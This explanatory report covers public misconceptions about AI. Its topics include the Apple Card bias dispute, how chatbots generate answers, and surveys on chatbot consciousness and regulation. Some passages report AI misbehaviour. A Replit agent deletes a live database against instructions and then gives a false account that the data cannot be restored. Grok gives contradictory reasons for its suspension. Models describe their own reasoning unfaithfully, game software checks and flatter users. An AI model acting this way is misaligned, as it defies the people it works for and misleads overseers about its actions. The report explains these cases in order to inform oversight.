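After the department published its findings, Twitter users kept reporting gaps between spouses' credit limits and said they still believed the algorithm was biased. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, has an entry titled *Apple Card's Credit Assessment Algorithm Allegedly Discriminated against Women*. It describes reports that men got much higher limits than women "with equal credit qualifications", a claim the department tested and did not confirm. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) includes the card in a table of major reported incidents of discrimination in hiring, although the complaint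 was about credit.

Other research describes the outcome more accurately. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) reports that the department found no evidence of deliberate discrimination but did find deficiencies in service and transparency. It omits that the department also found no unlawful disparate impact.

### The disputes that went unanswered

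On 23 October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) penalized both companies over a separate issue. They had often mishandled customers' reports of wrong or fraudulent charges. Federal rules require a card issuer to acknowledge a written billing complaint within 30 days and to resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Goldman, the bank sent late, or never sent, about 157,000 acknowledgements and 145,000 resolution letters between August 2019 and at least December 2021.

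Goldman also held customers liable in tens of thousands of cases of alleged unauthorized use without first investigating properly. In hundreds of cases it reported disputed amounts to credit agencies too early, which affected those customers' creditworthiness. Four days before the launch, the bank's directors heard in a presentation that the disputes system was "not fully ready". The contract let Apple seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused.

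Apple ran the part of the dispute process that customers saw. A customer would select a charge on an iPhone and send a message, which Apple was supposed to pass on to Goldman. In June 2020 Apple added a second form. In its separate order against Apple, the bureau found that tens of thousands of people did not complete this form. Apple did not forward their disputes, and nobody investigated them. Both companies also misled customers into expecting that they would automatically get interest-free instalments when they bought Apple devices. For some months the option did not appear in browsers other than Apple's Safari.

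Goldman had to pay a $45 million penalty and set aside $19.8 million for customers, and Apple had to pay $25 million. Neither company admitted the findings. According to Banking Dive, Apple said it "strongly disagrees" with the bureau's account and had fixed "inadvertent issues" years earlier. The CFPB's case page, *Apple Inc*, shows that the bureau ended its order against Apple on 22 September 2025, after Apple had paid. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* describes this as one of a string of early terminations.

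In its orders, the bureau blamed faulty software, poor procedures and staff mistakes for these problems, and did not blame AI. The case is therefore not an alignment failure, but the harm was real and can be compared with the suspected bias.

### Did the bias complaint delay the discovery?

Displacement, the last of the four steps in the distortion claim, is at least possible here. The New York department was investigating the card from November 2019 to March 2021, while the disputes were going wrong. It had access to the bank's records, talked to customers and criticized customer service. The complaints it discussed were about unexplained limits, differences between spouses and the lack of authorized users, not disputed charges. If investigators had started by asking generally how the card treated its customers, they might have found the problem sooner.

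There is no evidence that regulators would have found the Apple Card's billing problems sooner without the bias complaint. Fair lending and billing disputes fall under different rules, and the examiners who ran the regression specialized in lending outcomes. The federal bureau was a separate agency, and New York's inquiry did not take up its staff. By 2022 Goldman had disclosed that the bureau was investigating its handling of refunds and billing disputes, according to KSL's *Apple and Goldman Sachs ordered to pay $89M after Apple Card failures*. There is no record of what prompted that investigation. The bureau's orders do not mention the bias complaint, so we also can't say that the publicity helped.

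The bias complaint led the New York regulator to criticize the hurried launch more than three years before the bureau described the contract behind it. Customers had also noticed the real failures themselves, and tens of thousands complained about the instalment plans alone. But a missing refund looks like one person's bad luck, and only someone with access to the bank's records can see that it has happened 100,000 times.

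## How people think chatbots work

When New York's regulator asked about individual Apple Card limits, Goldman Sachs could cite an applicant's income, debts or missed payments. A chatbot's answer is computed from billions of numbers, and nobody can identify the reasons for it in the same way. Yet anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and get a fluent explanation. The belief that these explanations are reliable is one of several folk theories about chatbots. Judging those theories requires a rough idea of how chatbots work.

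### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is a product built around a language model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) briefly describes the parts, and most of what follows agrees with that description.

Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text. The model receives a passage as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The training software then checks which token actually came next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make that token a little more probable. The size of the error is:

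loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

When a training passage reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the loss is 1.39 if the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.25 and 0.36 if it gave 0.7. Over a very large number of adjustments that lower this loss, the model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict text.

A model with only this training tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Developers therefore train it on example requests paired with good responses. People then compare responses, and the developers adjust the model toward the kind that people prefer. Companies also reward models for solving problems that software can check, such as writing code that passes its tests. All of this further training changes the same weights.

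Once training ends, the model's weights stay fixed. During a conversation, the model's input is the company's standing instructions plus everything the user and the chatbot have written so far. This input is the model's working memory, and its size is limited.

The software builds the answer one token at a time. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" 70%, "Sydney" 25% and a third word 5%. If the software always takes the most probable word, every user gets Canberra. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, about a quarter of users get Sydney. Most products allow something in between through a setting called temperature (T). The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, Canberra gets 88% and Sydney 11%. The same question can therefore get different answers on different days, even though the model hasn't changed.

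Products add other parts around the model. Web search puts pages into the working memory. Tools let the model's output run a program or query a database, and the result goes into the working memory before the model continues. Some products also keep notes about a user outside the model and insert them into later conversations. An agent is what developers call a system that works through many such steps toward a goal. Its model still produces tokens, but some of them can trigger actions such as booking a hotel room or deleting a file.

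### What Americans think happens

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, weighted to represent the country. They published the full dataset, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed it. One question was what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. The table adds the part of each answer that is true.

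| Answer | Share | Kernel of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Many chatbots search the web or a set of documents first |
| Guessing the next words from patterns it learned | 28% | The model does produce text this way |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Companies write standing instructions for the chatbot |
| A person in the background writes the answer | 6% | People write example answers for training |

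The public as a whole did hardly better than chance, since random guessing among four answers would be right 25% of the time and the poll had a margin of error of 3.2 points. But people were not guessing randomly, since nearly half chose the database and almost nobody chose the hidden person. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing the answer marked correct and 44% choosing the database.

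Most respondents (86%) identified writing and answering questions with text as what chatbots are for, but fewer knew how the systems learn. Only 39% said that AI reads huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote rules for writing and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Just over half (51%) knew that "hallucination" means making things up.

The idea that chatbots look up answers in a database is understandably popular. Many people encounter AI on a search page, and 60% of American adults said in February 2026 that they read AI summaries above search results (Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026)). People also use chatbots mainly to search for information, according to Search Engine Journal. Someone who types a question into a box and gets a fact back could reasonably guess that a chatbot works like a search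 engine.

The answer marked correct is incomplete. If a user asks about last night's football result and the chatbot finds the score on a news site, "looking it up" describes what happened better than "guessing" does. "Guessing" also leaves out everything developers do after the first round of training. Because the poll allowed only one choice, respondents who knew about both prediction and search had to leave one out. The 45% therefore probably includes some people who understand the product fairly well, though the words "exact answer" should have led them to reject that option.

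Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much, and suggests that this may lie behind many problems with AI misinformation. That is plausible, but the poll did not measure trust in answers. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for doubt. Whatever they thought was happening inside the chatbot, people in this British study who used one to learn about politics came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to the same extent as people who searched the web themselves. The study covered only politics, though, and a search engine is not a very high standard.

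### Hotel bookings and libraries

Interviews show where such ideas come from, which multiple-choice questions can't. In focus groups for *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) found that people formed theories about chatbots by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. These theories shaped how they used chatbots.

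For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues asked 21 Americans to go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with made-up personal details, once using Google's Gemini with Google Hotels and once using ChatGPT with the travel site Expedia. The participants then drew a diagram of where they thought the data had gone.

The 21 participants understood Gemini in four ways. Four thought it handled most of the task and passed their details to Google, but their trust in Google did not extend to Gemini. Four thought it was only an interface through which Google received their details. Four treated Gemini and Google as the same thing. The other nine saw Gemini as a go-between that passed requests to Google Hotels, and did not include the parent company in this process. All 21 also saw ChatGPT as a go-between that passed requests to Expedia.

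Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had them about ChatGPT. This surprised the researchers, since earlier studies had generally found that people worried more about outside companies than about a firm's own services. They suggest that Expedia's familiar logo showed people where their data was going, while Google's services were hard to tell apart.

The study's results suggest that how people think a chatbot works is not the main reason for their concerns. Nine people saw both Gemini and ChatGPT as go-betweens, yet eight of them had concerns about Gemini and three about ChatGPT. Gemini appeared to complete the booking itself, whereas ChatGPT sent people to Expedia for the last step, and some participants already distrusted Google. The study can't separate these influences.

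Wang and colleagues consider all four pictures incomplete or inaccurate. The go-between picture leaves out OpenAI, which receives everything the user types. People worried about privacy have good reason to ask what the company keeps, but most of the 21 had a diagram of ChatGPT that would not lead them to ask.

The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organization, interviewed people in the United States and India who use chatbots at least weekly. According to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees lacked words for what a chatbot does, so they described it as "thinking" and "reading". Some meant this as shorthand, but others assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library". Most took links as proof of accuracy and rarely opened them. One American saw no need to check because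 "you can always double check if you want to".

People also form such theories about image generators. Di Lodovico (2025) interviewed 20 people about Stable Diffusion for *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, and some explained its pictures by attributing "mental states" to the model.

### Six misconceptions among people who know more

Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, looks at people who write and make rules about language models. He argues that even a researcher can hold a technical theory and a folk theory at the same time. He lists six misconceptions, each of which mistakes one accurate observation for a complete explanation.

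One misconception is that language models "just" predict the next word, or are "stochastic parrots". The second phrase comes from a 2021 critique that also covered the scale of the models, the sources of their data and the harms of human-like text. Developers do train the models to predict the next token, but further training changes what the models produce, and tools change what the product can do. Lin cites a system that connected a language model to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where models without tools scored at most 0.44. CNTI comes close to this misconception when it corrects its interviewees by saying that chatbots answer from patterns and "not based on reasoning". Some people would say a model is reasoning when it works through an unfamiliar mathematics problem, and having learned to do this from patterns doesn't rule that out.

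Others call the models "the average of the internet". Training does favour common patterns, and chatbots with cautious settings often produce bland text. But a model learns a range of possible continuations, and its output depends on the prompt and on settings such as temperature. Developers can also pair a model with software that checks its proposals. One such system, AlphaEvolve, matched the best known solutions to most of the 67 mathematical problems it worked on and improved on several.

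The belief that models simply memorize their training data has a firmer basis, because models sometimes reproduce passages word for word, which raises questions about privacy and copyright. Lin argues that most output recombines patterns from many sources, and that people should check case by case whether a given text is a copy.

People make opposite errors about memory, believing that a chatbot remembers everything about its user or that it remembers nothing. The model's weights do not change during a chat, so it is not learning about the user as they talk. But the product may keep notes and logs, and Lin's diagram of a chatbot shows that companies may reuse those logs to train later models. A user who says "it learns from my chats" may therefore be wrong about what happens during the chat but right that the company uses chats for training.

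A fifth misconception is that training on human preferences adds a thin, removable filter over a neutral core. Companies do use separate filters, but preference training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the model wasn't neutral before that training, because the text it learned from wasn't. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Filters in the official app interrupt or overwrite answers about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and the weights also produce refusals. Outside groups have retrained or edited the weights to remove most of the refusals while largely preserving the model's abilities.

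That example supports the misconception more than Lin acknowledges. If outsiders can easily remove a trained-in restriction, "removable" is a fair description, even though "neutral core" is not. A regulator would be wrong to conclude from Lin's argument that safety training must be hard to remove from a downloadable model because it is in the weights.

The last pair of opposing beliefs is that models think like humans and that they understand nothing. In a September 2025 survey of 353 American adults, 37% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions and 47% said it did not, according to Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*. Lin places the truth between the two beliefs, since models can do many tasks that require using information appropriately but lack a body and don't keep learning from experience.

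He goes further and states that chatbots have no human-like understanding, no unified beliefs or intentions, and no consciousness. This is his least secure claim, because he supports it mainly with an earlier paper of his own, and philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about each part of it. Whether chatbots have intentions may matter less for oversight than it seems, because an agent that deletes failing tests is pursuing something its user didn't want, whether or not anyone would call that an intention.

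His account of training also covers only example responses and human preferences. It omits rewarding models for solving problems that software can check. A model trained this way can learn to satisfy the check without doing the task, which is one of the main ways alignment can fail. A reader could avoid all six misconceptions and still not know about this risk.

### Do publishers' rules contain the misconceptions?

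Lin then looks for the misconceptions in the AI policies of three organizations that publish research: SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA). He reports finding all of them except the one about removable filters.

Lin's quotations support this less well than his table of them suggests. The APS warns that models "can generate content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible", which is true and doesn't imply that they merely string words together. SAGE's statement that models "could inadvertently reproduce significant text chunks" is also true. Both publishers caution that some models have no information from after a certain date. Lin puts this under "the average of the internet", but being out of date is a different fault from being average.

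The APA's statement that the organization running a chatbot "will likely have access" to what authors type into it is good advice for anyone using an ordinary online service. But it does not distinguish this case from that of an author who runs a downloaded model on their own computer and shares nothing with anyone, so Lin's objection has some force here. The clearest example is a sentence that SAGE and the APS share, which calls these systems "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". This is a broad, unhedged claim about minds in a document about manuscripts.

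Lin chose three organizations and picked passages from their policies. He did not count how many publishers make such statements or show that the wording changed any rule. He approves of the policies' requirements that authors disclose their use of AI, check citations and protect confidential material, so a publisher's rules can be sensible even if its reasoning about creativity is doubtful.

The rules also seem to have had little effect. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, most requiring disclosure. AI-assisted writing kept rising, authors rarely disclosed it, and journals with a policy did not differ detectably from those without one. Better theory in the preamble would probably not have changed that.

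### Asking a chatbot why it went wrong

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no further changes. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, it generated a confession that it had "panicked" and a claim that the earlier data could not be restored. Lemkin tried restoring the data anyway and succeeded.

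Many people read the agent's confession as inside information about what had happened. This was partly right, because the agent's working memory held a record of the commands it had run. A model with such a record can often report its actions correctly, and anyone can check the report against the logs.

Whether the data could be restored depended on how Replit's product worked, which the model's training text may not have covered. The deletion resulted from calculations inside the model, and the model has no record of them. It does have a conversation in which an angry user is demanding an explanation, and in its training text, people facing such demands usually apologize and mention their emotions. This reading of the Replit case is an inference from how the models work, since nobody has published a trace of the calculations.

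Lemkin's questions may also have shaped the replies. The engineer Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin pressed the agent hard, even asking it to write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support staff. Because Lemkin asked for the letter, it is not evidence that the agent was contrite or of what caused the incident.

A second example came a few weeks later from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 11 August 2025, Musk's platform X briefly suspended Grok's account. When users asked why, Grok gave at least three contradictory answers (Gizmodo, 2025). One was that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Other replies cited technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and wrong answers that users had flagged, according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row*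 (2025).

Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". The genocide explanation could still be correct, since Musk had an interest in playing it down and X gave no official reason, leaving the cause a mystery (NDTV, 2025). But Grok's output hardly supports it, because a system that produces several incompatible reasons would probably have produced that one whether or not it was true. Someone who asked Grok only once would have seen one confident reason and no sign of the others.

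Sampling accounts for some of this variety. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), a repost of an article by the journalist Benj Edwards, points out that a model may describe its own abilities a little differently each time it gets the same prompt.

Research supports most of this scepticism. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. It had learned to describe addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add.

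Another Anthropic team added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, one of the company's models mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time, even though it wrote that reasoning before the answer and not as a justification afterwards.

A chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which chatbots were overconfident even when they were wrong. The researchers still think it is worth asking a chatbot how confident it is, because low reported confidence is a good reason to distrust the answer. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports a less rigorous demonstration, in which ChatGPT predicted that a pen would tip when a YouTuber let go of one end. The YouTuber then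 let go on live video but held the pen level with one hand, and ChatGPT replied that it had seen the pen rotate "exactly as expected".

However, the 2024 experiment *Looking Inward* found some evidence that models know things about themselves that records of their behaviour don't contain. It trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and each did so better than a different model trained on the same records. This held for simple tasks but not for harder ones. These studies also used older models, so self-reports may now be more or less accurate.

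A chatbot's false claim about itself can easily go unnoticed, because most people don't consistently check what chatbots tell them. In an April 2026 survey by the marketing firm Clear Spark Digital (2026), only 17.4% of AI users said they always verify the information they get, though this figure comes from a press release and deserves some caution. When CNTI's interviewees checked an answer, they most often compared responses from two chatbots, but chatbots trained on much the same text can make the same error.

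Investigators can use a model's account of its mistake as a lead, but they have to base their findings on logs and permissions. The agent's confession to Lemkin was about panic, but anyone who checked its permissions would have found that it could write to the live database. Goedecke notes that commentators had already called giving it that access silly.

### Which rules each picture suggests

People who believe different things about chatbots should want different rules. The pairings below are inferences, not survey results.

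| Picture of a chatbot | Rules it suggests | Risk from agents that it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up answers | Accuracy labels, source credits | Every statement is accurate and the action is harmful |
| Follows a script | Official approval of the script | The agent does something that nobody wrote |
| Predicts words | Warnings that answers may be wrong | The agent is competent and finds a way round a safeguard |
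| Is a person, or like one | Disclosure that it is a machine | The agent discloses this and still exceeds its permissions |
| Carries messages | Consent before data goes to another company | The agent spends money or changes files on the user's behalf |

An accuracy label makes most sense for a database, where an error is a bad entry that somebody can correct. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, names four possible sources of a chatbot's false statements: the limits of what it knows, gaps in its data, the way it generates text, and training toward the wrong goals. Correcting entries would address at most one of these. A label could still help users decide when to check an answer, provided somebody has tested the chatbot on the kind of question they are asking.

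Links to sources help people who follow them, but CNTI's interviews suggest that many people won't, and that the links will make them trust the text more. A rule requiring links could therefore increase trust in chatbots' answers without making them more accurate, unless it also required each linked page to support the sentence it is attached to. A regulator could check a sample of answers for that support.

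Disclosure rules can also miss the problem they are meant to solve. After American lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented, some courts ordered lawyers to disclose or certify any use of AI. Lin objects that such orders regulate AI in general, when the danger was fabricated sources. Under a broad order, even a lawyer who used AI to fix punctuation must disclose it. Requiring lawyers to confirm that every cited case exists would have addressed the problem directly.

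Telling people they are talking to a chatbot does not protect them from being steered by it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of responses, one neutral and one manipulative. Participants readily noticed overconfidence or a commercial agenda, but often took flattery and excessive length for ordinary helpfulness, even though they all knew they were judging a machine. This risk is especially hard to see for people who think a chatbot looks up answers in a database, because they do not expect it to flatter them.

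It is still unclear whether people's ideas of how chatbots work shape the rules they ask for. Mishra did not compare what the database group wanted with what other respondents wanted, although the public dataset may allow it. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict control of advanced AI, offers some indirect evidence. People who scored higher on its knowledge questions wanted heavier regulation. Low scorers also had concerns, but they were more willing to rely on the companies for guidance, as were frequent users. If this pattern holds up, misunderstanding may weaken demands for oversight more than it misdirects them. Education or politics could also explain both the scores and the opinions.

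The most important controls on AI agents determine what they can access and who can stop them. These include requiring approval before an irreversible step and preventing the agent from altering a live database or editing logs. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a reference book has no particular reason to ask for these controls.

After Replit's agent deleted his live database, Lemkin posted its confession in public. The post went viral, probably because a story about a machine panicking and apologizing is more interesting than one about a badly set permission. Replit's chief executive responded that the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began separating its agent's development databases from live ones.

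## Belief in conscious AI and the laws against AI personhood

Anyone who took the Replit agent's confession literally had to believe that software can panic, and many people suspect something similar of chatbots. Researchers who study this distinguish consciousness, which means having experiences of some kind, from sentience, which means having experiences that feel good or bad.

Legal personhood is separate from consciousness. A legal person can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, although nobody thinks they have feelings. Several American legislatures have considered the possibility that AI might one day claim to be a person, and some bills would also declare that AI is not sentient.

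### How many people think AI is conscious

In mid-2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 Americans about ChatGPT. Colombatto told Imprint, her university's student newspaper, that 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to it, from "a little bit" to as much as a human has. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* summarized the result as "Most people say yes".

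That summary is misleading, as a later survey with the same question shows. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). This time 57% chose a number above 1, but the median was 6. Someone who answers 4 probably doubts very much that ChatGPT is conscious but doesn't want to rule it out.

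The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, asks more bluntly in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient. It defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), which analyses the 2021 and 2023 surveys, reports that 18.8% of respondents said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (Sentience Institute, 2026) puts the share saying yes at about 17% in November 2026, compared with 18% in 2021. The difference is well within the margin of error of about three points, so the arrival of ChatGPT and its rivals has hardly changed the answer.

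| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Americans, 2023 | How conscious is ChatGPT, from 1 to 100? | 67% above 1 |
| 410 Americans, 2024 | The same | 57% above 1, median 6 |
| 1,099 Americans, AIMS 2024 | Are any existing robots or AIs sentient? | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
| 1,510 Americans on Prolific, 2024 | The same | 11% yes, 64% no, 25% not sure |
| 1,344 Americans, AIMS 2026 | The same | 17% yes |

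The table also shows that results depend on where respondents are recruited. Many psychologists recruit through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and Colombatto and colleagues used it for the 2024 survey. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the AIMS questions to Prolific users and to a sample matched more closely to the census. The Prolific users were better educated and more liberal, and 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other group. Fewer of them thought that sentient AI already existed. Adjusting for the differences in age, politics or experience did not close the gap, so researchers cannot simply correct a Prolific result to get a national one.

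### What makes a chatbot seem conscious

People seem more likely to see consciousness in a chatbot that expresses emotion or reflects on itself than in one that merely sounds well informed. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey that found this pattern among readers of chatbot dialogue. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* adds other cues, including phrases such as "I might be wrong" and references to the speaker's own past. But in the dialogue survey, the same feature made some readers more inclined to see consciousness and others less.

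*The Embodied Hijack* cites evidence that people still perceive a mind in an AI system after researchers tell them it is artificial. People with technical expertise can also perceive a mind in AI. In 2022 a Google engineer concluded that LaMDA, an unreleased company chatbot, was sentient, based on its ability to discuss emotions, morality and its own awareness. Google rejected the claim.

The evidence on whether frequent use leads people to see AI as conscious is mixed. Colombatto and Fleming found that people more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to it, and Colombatto and colleagues mention an experiment in which reading as few as three chatbot answers raised people's estimates of its mental capacities. Within the AIMS samples, too, people with more exposure to AI tended to see more of a mind in it. But the share of Americans who saw AI as having emotions or feelings rose between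 2021 and 2023, then fell back to its 2021 level by 2026, even as chatbot use grew enormously. Perhaps chatbots seemed alive when they were new and less so once people were used to them. It is also possible that people who see a mind in a chatbot use it more.

### A five-minute video about companions

The way other people talk about chatbots also affects which mental capacities people attribute to them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2024 experiment that randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to four groups. Three groups each watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and the fourth watched nothing. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and an explanation of how the models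 learn from data. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings, averaging 2.76 compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The gap was about half a point for both emotional capacities (2.15 versus 1.62) and cognitive ones such as reasoning (5.00 versus 4.47). Ratings of bodily capacities did not change. The result held without the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers were not only repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos did not lower ratings compared with no video.

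An average of 2.15 out of 7 is still a low rating for emotions, so the video made people somewhat less sure that chatbots have no feelings without convincing them that chatbots do. Some viewers may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. Still, Chen and colleagues found the same effect in August 2025 with 604 new participants and a shorter list of ten capacities. Companies that advertise AI friends repeat the companion message many times, but nobody has measured the effect of months of exposure.

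The second experiment also tested whether the videos changed how people used a chatbot's answers. Participants answered eight factual questions with the help of an invented chatbot called Theta, whose answers were sometimes wrong or self-contradictory. They agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video did make people less likely to accept self-contradictory answers. Those who saw it accepted 57% of them, compared with 62% among all participants.

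Colombatto and colleagues looked for a similar link between belief and behaviour. Their participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answer after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to take the advice, while people who rated it as more intelligent were much more likely to. This counts against the worry that people who believe AI is conscious will simply follow a chatbot's advice, at least for questions about population. However, people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious did say they trusted it more in general.

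### Is the belief false?

Like the Replit agent's panic, a chatbot's talk of feelings is weak evidence that it has any, because a model trained on human writing would produce such talk whether or not it had feelings. Most people who believe AI is conscious do so for reasons like this.

Some researchers have better reasons for thinking AI could be conscious, based on what happens inside the system. According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialized processes that run unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" makes it available to all of them at once. A person can then report it, remember it and act on it. If the theory is right, consciousness depends on how a system is organized, not on whether it is made of cells. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the theory's leading advocate, argued with two collaborators in 2017 that self-driving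 cars could be conscious after a few modifications.

In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues found something like a workspace in the middle layers of a large language model, a part of its internal activity whose contents the model can report. In a commentary, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) agree that it closely resembles the human workspace in several respects and that the machine "approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing". They also stress differences, including in anatomy and sense of self, and propose further tests.

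Even a perfect match would settle the matter only for people who accept the theory. Integrated information theory, a rival, ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of a system, and its supporters generally conclude that ordinary computers have next to no consciousness, whatever program they run. Other sceptics point out that chatbots have no body and nothing like the biological basis of emotion. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* assesses LaMDA against existing criteria for consciousness and treats the claim that it was conscious as part of a wider habit, among scholars as well as journalists, of describing software in human terms. In *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, Schneider thinks that language models like ChatGPT are not conscious but that some other existing AI systems are serious contenders.

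The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that experts do not know whether near-term AI could be conscious. He writes that it may be impossible, but not obviously so, since the leading advocate of a leading theory takes the possibility seriously. This seems right, so the belief that chatbots are conscious isn't a misbelief, because the evidence doesn't contradict it. It is still a mistake to be sure that a chatbot is conscious after a moving conversation, or to be sure that it isn't because "it's just a program".

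Whether an AI system has goals is a different question from whether it is conscious, and a more pressing one for oversight. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out the argument that people can predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as an assistant with certain beliefs and aims, and that the success of these predictions is some reason to think it has them. The argument supports at most beliefs and aims, not feelings, because a chess player can predict a chess program by assuming that it wants to win without assuming that it enjoys winning.

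Public discussion often confuses whether an AI can feel with what it can do. *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) describes artificial general intelligence as "sentient machines", although "artificial general intelligence" usually refers to a system's abilities and not its feelings. A reader who accepts that description could easily conclude that an AI without feelings poses no danger of escaping control.

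### Do beliefs about AI minds drive demands for control?

The AIMS surveys give some reason to doubt that belief in sentient AI explains the growing support for banning its development. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought sentient AI already existed stayed at 17% or 18%, while support for a ban rose from 58% to 69%. The share who expected sentient machines to be harmful also rose, from 69% to 82%.

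People have also become less generous toward AI. The share who agreed that sentient AI deserves respect fell from 75% to 64%, and support for welfare standards fell from 59% to 51%. Gault reports that in 2026 only 31% supported legal rights for AI and 85% wanted it to be subservient to humans. Janet Pauketat, who led the surveys, thinks people are reacting to sentient AI as if it had already arrived.

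Answers about a ban are hard to interpret because people can support one for opposite reasons. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose proposal for a moratorium helped inspire the survey question, wanted to prevent artificial suffering, while many respondents presumably want to protect themselves.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to find out what predicts such demands. It uses a supplementary AIMS survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. (The 2024 survey had the same number of respondents, but they were different people.) The paper combines answers on a scale from 1 to 7 into one measure of support for slowing AI down, through public campaigns or regulation, and another of support for banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

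Age, sex, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI together explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in these measures. Adding trust in government, in AI companies and in AI itself raised this to between 20% and 28%. Adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. Perceived risk here means agreement that AI is likely to harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations, or to cause human extinction.

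Perceived risk was the strongest predictor. With the other measured variables held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk (about 1.6 points) was associated with 0.59 standard deviations more support for a ban, or almost one point on the seven-point scale, and 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down. People who trusted the government wanted more control of AI, and people who trusted AI itself wanted less. Trust in AI companies was associated with less support for slowing AI down, but had no detectable association with support for bans after accounting for perceived risk.

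The study did not include belief in AI minds as a predictor, so it cannot show that such beliefs caused anyone to support a ban. Someone might fear chatbots because they think chatbots are conscious, and want them banned as a result, but the analysis covers only the fear and the support for a ban.

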